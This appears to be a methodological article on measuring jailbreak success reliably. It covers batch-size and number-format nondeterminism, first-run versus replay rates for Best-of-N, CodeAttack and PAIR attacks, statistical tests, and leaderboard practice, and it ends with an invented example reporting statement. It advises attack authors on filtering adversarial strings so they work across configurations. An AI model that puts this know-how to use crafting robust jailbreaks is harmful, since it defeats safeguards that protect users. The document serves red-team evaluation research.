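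Each string should also be tested in both FP16 and BF16, because some strings work in only one and an organiser may not have announced the format. Failure in the second format is less concerning than failure at another batch size, because converting the model to that format can also round its weights.

Four batch sizes in two formats make eight configurations. Replaying 1,600 strings with 20-token targets in all eight generates 256,000 tokens, which equals the number of forward passes in a default GCG search for a single string.

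Authors should keep the strings that work in all eight configurations and continue the search for the rest, preferably with an objective that raises the probability of the least likely target token. If time runs out, they should submit the string that worked in the most configurations.

After this filtering, the success rate in those eight configurations is 100% by construction, so it can't be used to predict how well the strings will work elsewhere. To estimate that, the author needs to test them in a configuration that wasn't used for filtering, such as one with a different batch size or type of GPU.

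### First-run success and replay success

A search that tries many prompts can have a high success rate even if few of its prompts work twice. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured both the success rate and how often prompts worked again. The attack scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and adds typing errors, making new versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, at temperature 1, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%.

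The team then sent the successful prompts 100 more times at each of two temperatures. The table gives the share of these replays that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |

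The rows average about 29% and 33%, although the paper's own caption gives 32% and 47%.

Rounding explains little of why prompts that succeed once often fail when repeated. At temperature 1, the search kept a prompt after a single success, which was often luck. At temperature 0, some prompts nearly always worked and the others nearly always failed. The services' answers still varied a little, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to floating-point differences and to splitting the work between machines.

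They also sent the original, unscrambled requests 500 times at temperature 0. The success rate barely rose with the number of attempts, so resending a plain request in the hope of a favourable batch is a poor attack.

A paper should give both rates. The first-run rate measures what an attacker with 10,000 tries can achieve, and the replay rate measures how often a published prompt will work for somebody else.

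The replay rate also needs a stated denominator. Suppose 90 of 100 strings work in the first run. In the replay, 85 of those 90 work again, and so do 2 of the 10 that had failed. The replay success rate is 87% across all strings (87 of 100) but 94% across the first-run successes (85 of 90). Replaying only the first-run successes would miss the 2 strings that worked only in the replay.

### When 100 attempts are one attempt

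Batching noise can make a single attempt look like a search. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe finding this error in their own comparison of the scrambling attack with CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a program for the model to complete. They gave each attack 100 attempts per behaviour and counted a behaviour as broken if any attempt succeeded.

While preparing a larger run, the team found that CodeAttack had sent only one distinct prompt for each behaviour, because the attack fills in a fixed template. The target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 answers differed only because the serving software had batched the requests differently.

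The saved text looked normal because the model had produced every answer. The average success rate per answer was still valid, but the share of behaviours broken within 100 attempts was not, because it counted a behaviour as broken if the judge scored any of 100 batching variations of the same answer as a success. The team audited 95 sets of results and found this fault in 6 of the 18 from the affected round, and in the matching sets from three earlier rounds. They raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran the whole comparison.

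Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing a simple check with any result of this kind:

$$d = \frac{\text{median number of distinct responses per behaviour}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of attempts. After the repair, $d$ was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main results. A low value can occur without an error, for example when a defence answers every blocked prompt with the same sentence, so it is treated as a warning and not as proof.

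A high $d$ doesn't prove that the attempts were separate either, since some services' outputs vary considerably even under greedy decoding. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. The same faulty experiment would therefore produce a much higher $d$ on Sonnet 4.6 than on Haiku 4.5. Reporting the temperature and the number of distinct prompts alongside $d$ resolves this ambiguity.

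### Requiring every attempt to succeed

The usual rule for repeated attempts counts one success in $k$ as enough. Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule, which they call Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). If $r_j$ is 1 when attempt $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

$$\mathrm{CAS}(r,k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

This measure is 1 only if all $k$ attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ succeed with probability $p^k$. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only about 35% of the time, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

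One study tested four attacks on five open models, with versions of Meta's Llama Guard as the judge. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%.

The whole drop came from the judge, because it disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0. The judge was apparently rereading saved answers. If the target model, which normally ran at temperature 0.5, had written a new answer for each verdict, some of the drop would probably have remained. The drop is a good reason to run the judge at temperature 0, but it isn't evidence about rounding, because the paper leaves hardware nondeterminism out of its scope.

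The sizes of these drops are uncertain. The confidence intervals in an appendix are for 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each, but the prompts come from JailbreakBench, which has 100 behaviours, and the main text mentions a set of ten prompts. With ten prompts and five seeds, even if all 50 runs were independent, the interval around PAIR's 80% would be about 67% to 89%, compared with about 79% to 81% for 5,000 runs.

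To test for rounding with CAS, each $r_j$ should come from a different configuration, because under greedy decoding in a fixed configuration CAS is the same for one attempt as for ten. A string would then count only if it worked at every batch size and in both formats, which is the filter suggested above for attack authors.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose an attack succeeds on 98 of 100 behaviours. A common way to show the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for a success rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ behaviours is

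$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, this gives about 93.0% to 99.4%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an upper limit of 100.7%.

The Wilson interval estimates how the attack would do on other behaviours of the same kind, provided that the 100 tested are like a random sample of such behaviours. It doesn't account for any change in the score from running the same 100 strings on another server.

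Now suppose that the same strings score 98 at one batch size and 96 at another. Both runs use the same behaviours, so we can see which verdicts changed, and the heavy overlap between the two Wilson intervals is irrelevant. Let $b$ be the number of verdicts that changed from success to failure and $c$ the number that changed from failure to success. The success rate falls by $(b-c)/n$, and the flip rate is $(b+c)/n$.

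The exact McNemar test uses only the behaviours that changed. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if a flip were equally likely in either direction:

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right)$$

For $b=2$ and $c=0$, $p$ is 0.5, since two fair coins land the same way half the time. Two flips are therefore no evidence that the second batch size lowers success in general. If every flip goes in the same direction, it takes six to bring $p$ below 0.05.

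A $p$ of 0.5 is no reason to doubt the two flips. If both configurations repeat exactly, those two strings will fail at the second batch size every time, and an entrant will lose the two points on every submission. The test also makes no sense for a set that contains only local successes, because $c$ has to be 0.

The average score can stay almost the same even when many individual results flip, as in the maths test by Du and colleagues. Nine results flipped in one direction and ten in the other, which gives a McNemar $p$ of 1 but a flip rate of 19% (Wilson interval about 13% to 28%). The flip rate matters to anyone who needs to know whether a particular prompt will work elsewhere, so a paper should report the flip counts in each direction, $b$ and $c$, as well as the two scores.

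The same test can compare two attacks. When Zhang and colleagues put a safety classifier in front of a Llama model, the scrambling attack broke 16 behaviours and CodeAttack broke 13. The scrambling attack alone broke ten behaviours and CodeAttack alone broke seven, so $p$ is 0.63 and the three-point lead could be due to chance.

Seeing no flips in a small test is also weak evidence that flips are rare. With 100 behaviours and no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.51%, as in Kadadekar's laptop study, a test of 100 behaviours would show no flips about 60% of the time. Running the same 100 behaviours in eight configurations doesn't give 800 independent observations, because a fragile string may fail in several configurations.

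### Running a leaderboard

Organisers should publish the evaluation code, number format, batch size, engine version and GPU type so that entrants can use the same setup. They should also say whether the batch size is fixed or a maximum, and how the engine groups and pads prompts of different lengths.

Entrants also need a local evaluator that matches the server. Since a container doesn't control which GPU an entrant uses, organisers could add a small file of harmless test strings with the token IDs and outputs that the server produces for them. Entrants whose machines produce different outputs would then know before submitting. Returning the generated text with each score would also help.

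The rules should explain before the contest how close scores will be handled. One option, which addresses rounding, is to run the leading entries at several batch sizes and let two teams share a rank if their order changes. Another is to compare the teams behaviour by behaviour with a McNemar test, to check whether one attack would also do better on new behaviours. This test requires a lead of at least six behaviours to separate two teams, so it could never separate scores of 98 and 97 out of 100. A contest that needs a single winner could instead rank teams by their average score over several announced configurations.

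*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium, but withholds the exact prompts and attack code because publishing them could help attackers and let developers tune their models to a known test. The benchmark team keeps the records and lets authorised auditors inspect them. Organisers who keep their attacks confidential can still publish the number format and batch size, because these settings give an attacker nothing useful.

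### Testing the configuration that users will get

A company that checks a model before release should test it with the number format, inference engine, range of batch sizes, compression and temperature it will use in deployment.

Temperature can matter far more than batch size. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering it. With 100 CodeAttack attempts per behaviour on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 59 of 100 behaviours at temperature 1 and 16 at temperature 0. A developer who tested only at temperature 0 would greatly overestimate how well the defence protects a chat product that samples its responses. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that comparisons between attacks don't require the target's temperature, because it changed the attacks' success rates by at most 18 percentage points and did not change their ranking. Temperature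 may not matter for ranking attacks, but an 18-point error is large when estimating how often a deployed model fails.

In a recent benchmark paper, Maple and colleagues send each harmful request to a model twice, once as written and once inside a jailbreak, "under the same inference conditions". They also record the experimental settings, model versions and judge configuration. Across eight open models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks.

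The models ran on Together AI's shared service, where a customer can't fix the batch size, so "the same conditions" probably doesn't include the same batch size. Batch variation is unlikely to explain an average difference of 7.57 points, since the net effect of batching in Kadadekar's tests was a few tenths of a point. It could change the sign of the difference for a single model if that difference is close to zero.

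The result of testing a hosted model also depends on which version the host is running. One of the eight was a Qwen model that Together AI served in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, so its score applies to the compressed version. Two other models the team had selected never finished the evaluation because Together AI changed its catalogue. A report on a hosted model should therefore give the date of the evaluation and the exact name of the version served.

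Nguyen and colleagues care more that the settings resemble ordinary use. They ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at temperature 0.8, the documented default of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. They accept greedy decoding as a control but argue that it hides variation users will see. In one experiment, Llama 2 answered each of 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times. Every request produced at least one answer that passed the keyword judge, and half produced at least one that passed the stricter judge. They recommend that researchers define success explicitly, give each attack the same number of responses, validate the judge, and report how failures accumulate over repeated requests.

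Their settings also show why the distinct-response check is worth publishing. They include a random seed of 0, and software that reused this seed for every request would normally produce the same answer 100 times. That evidently didn't happen here, because the keyword success rate rose from 0% with one answer per request to 100% with 100 answers. Readers have to infer this from the results, but a reported value of $d$ would show it directly.

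A tester can choose the settings that users will get, keep them the same for plain and attacked requests, and send each request many times. The record should include the number format, batch size, engine, temperature and other sampling settings.

If the deployed system uses greedy decoding, the evaluation should repeat each request at several batch sizes that cover the expected load. When the verdict on a response to a harmful request flips, someone should read the response, since many flips may be scoring errors, as in Kadadekar's manual check. There will usually be few such responses to read.

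### An example reporting statement

Every name, setting and number in this statement is invented.

> ExampleAttack produced one string for each of the 100 behaviours in ExampleBench 1.2, using 500 search steps with 512 candidates per step. The search did not stop early, and no strings were removed after replay. The released files contain each string as text and the token IDs that the target model received. The target was ExampleChat-8B, revision 3, in BF16 without compression, running on ExampleServe 4.1 with standard kernels and one Nvidia H100. Every batch held 32 prompts of equal length, and the engine did not reuse stored KV caches. Decoding was greedy, with a limit of 512 tokens and no system prompt. The judge, ExampleJudge-2, ran in BF16 at temperature 0 on one response at a time, and agreed with the majority of three human readers on 184 of 200 responses. In the first run, 91 of the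 100 strings succeeded (95% Wilson interval for new behaviours: 83.8% to 95.2%). When the same strings ran one at a time, 89 succeeded; three changed from success to failure and one from failure to success (exact McNemar p = 0.625). Two people read the four pairs of responses and judged three flips to be real changes in behaviour and one to be a judge error. Every string also ran at batch sizes 1, 8, 16 and 32 in both BF16 and FP16; 86 succeeded in all eight configurations and 93 in at least one. These eight runs used the same prompt for each behaviour, so they do not count as eight attempts by an attacker. The evaluation did not test the configuration of the public ExampleChat service, which uses FP8 weights and a temperature of 0.7.
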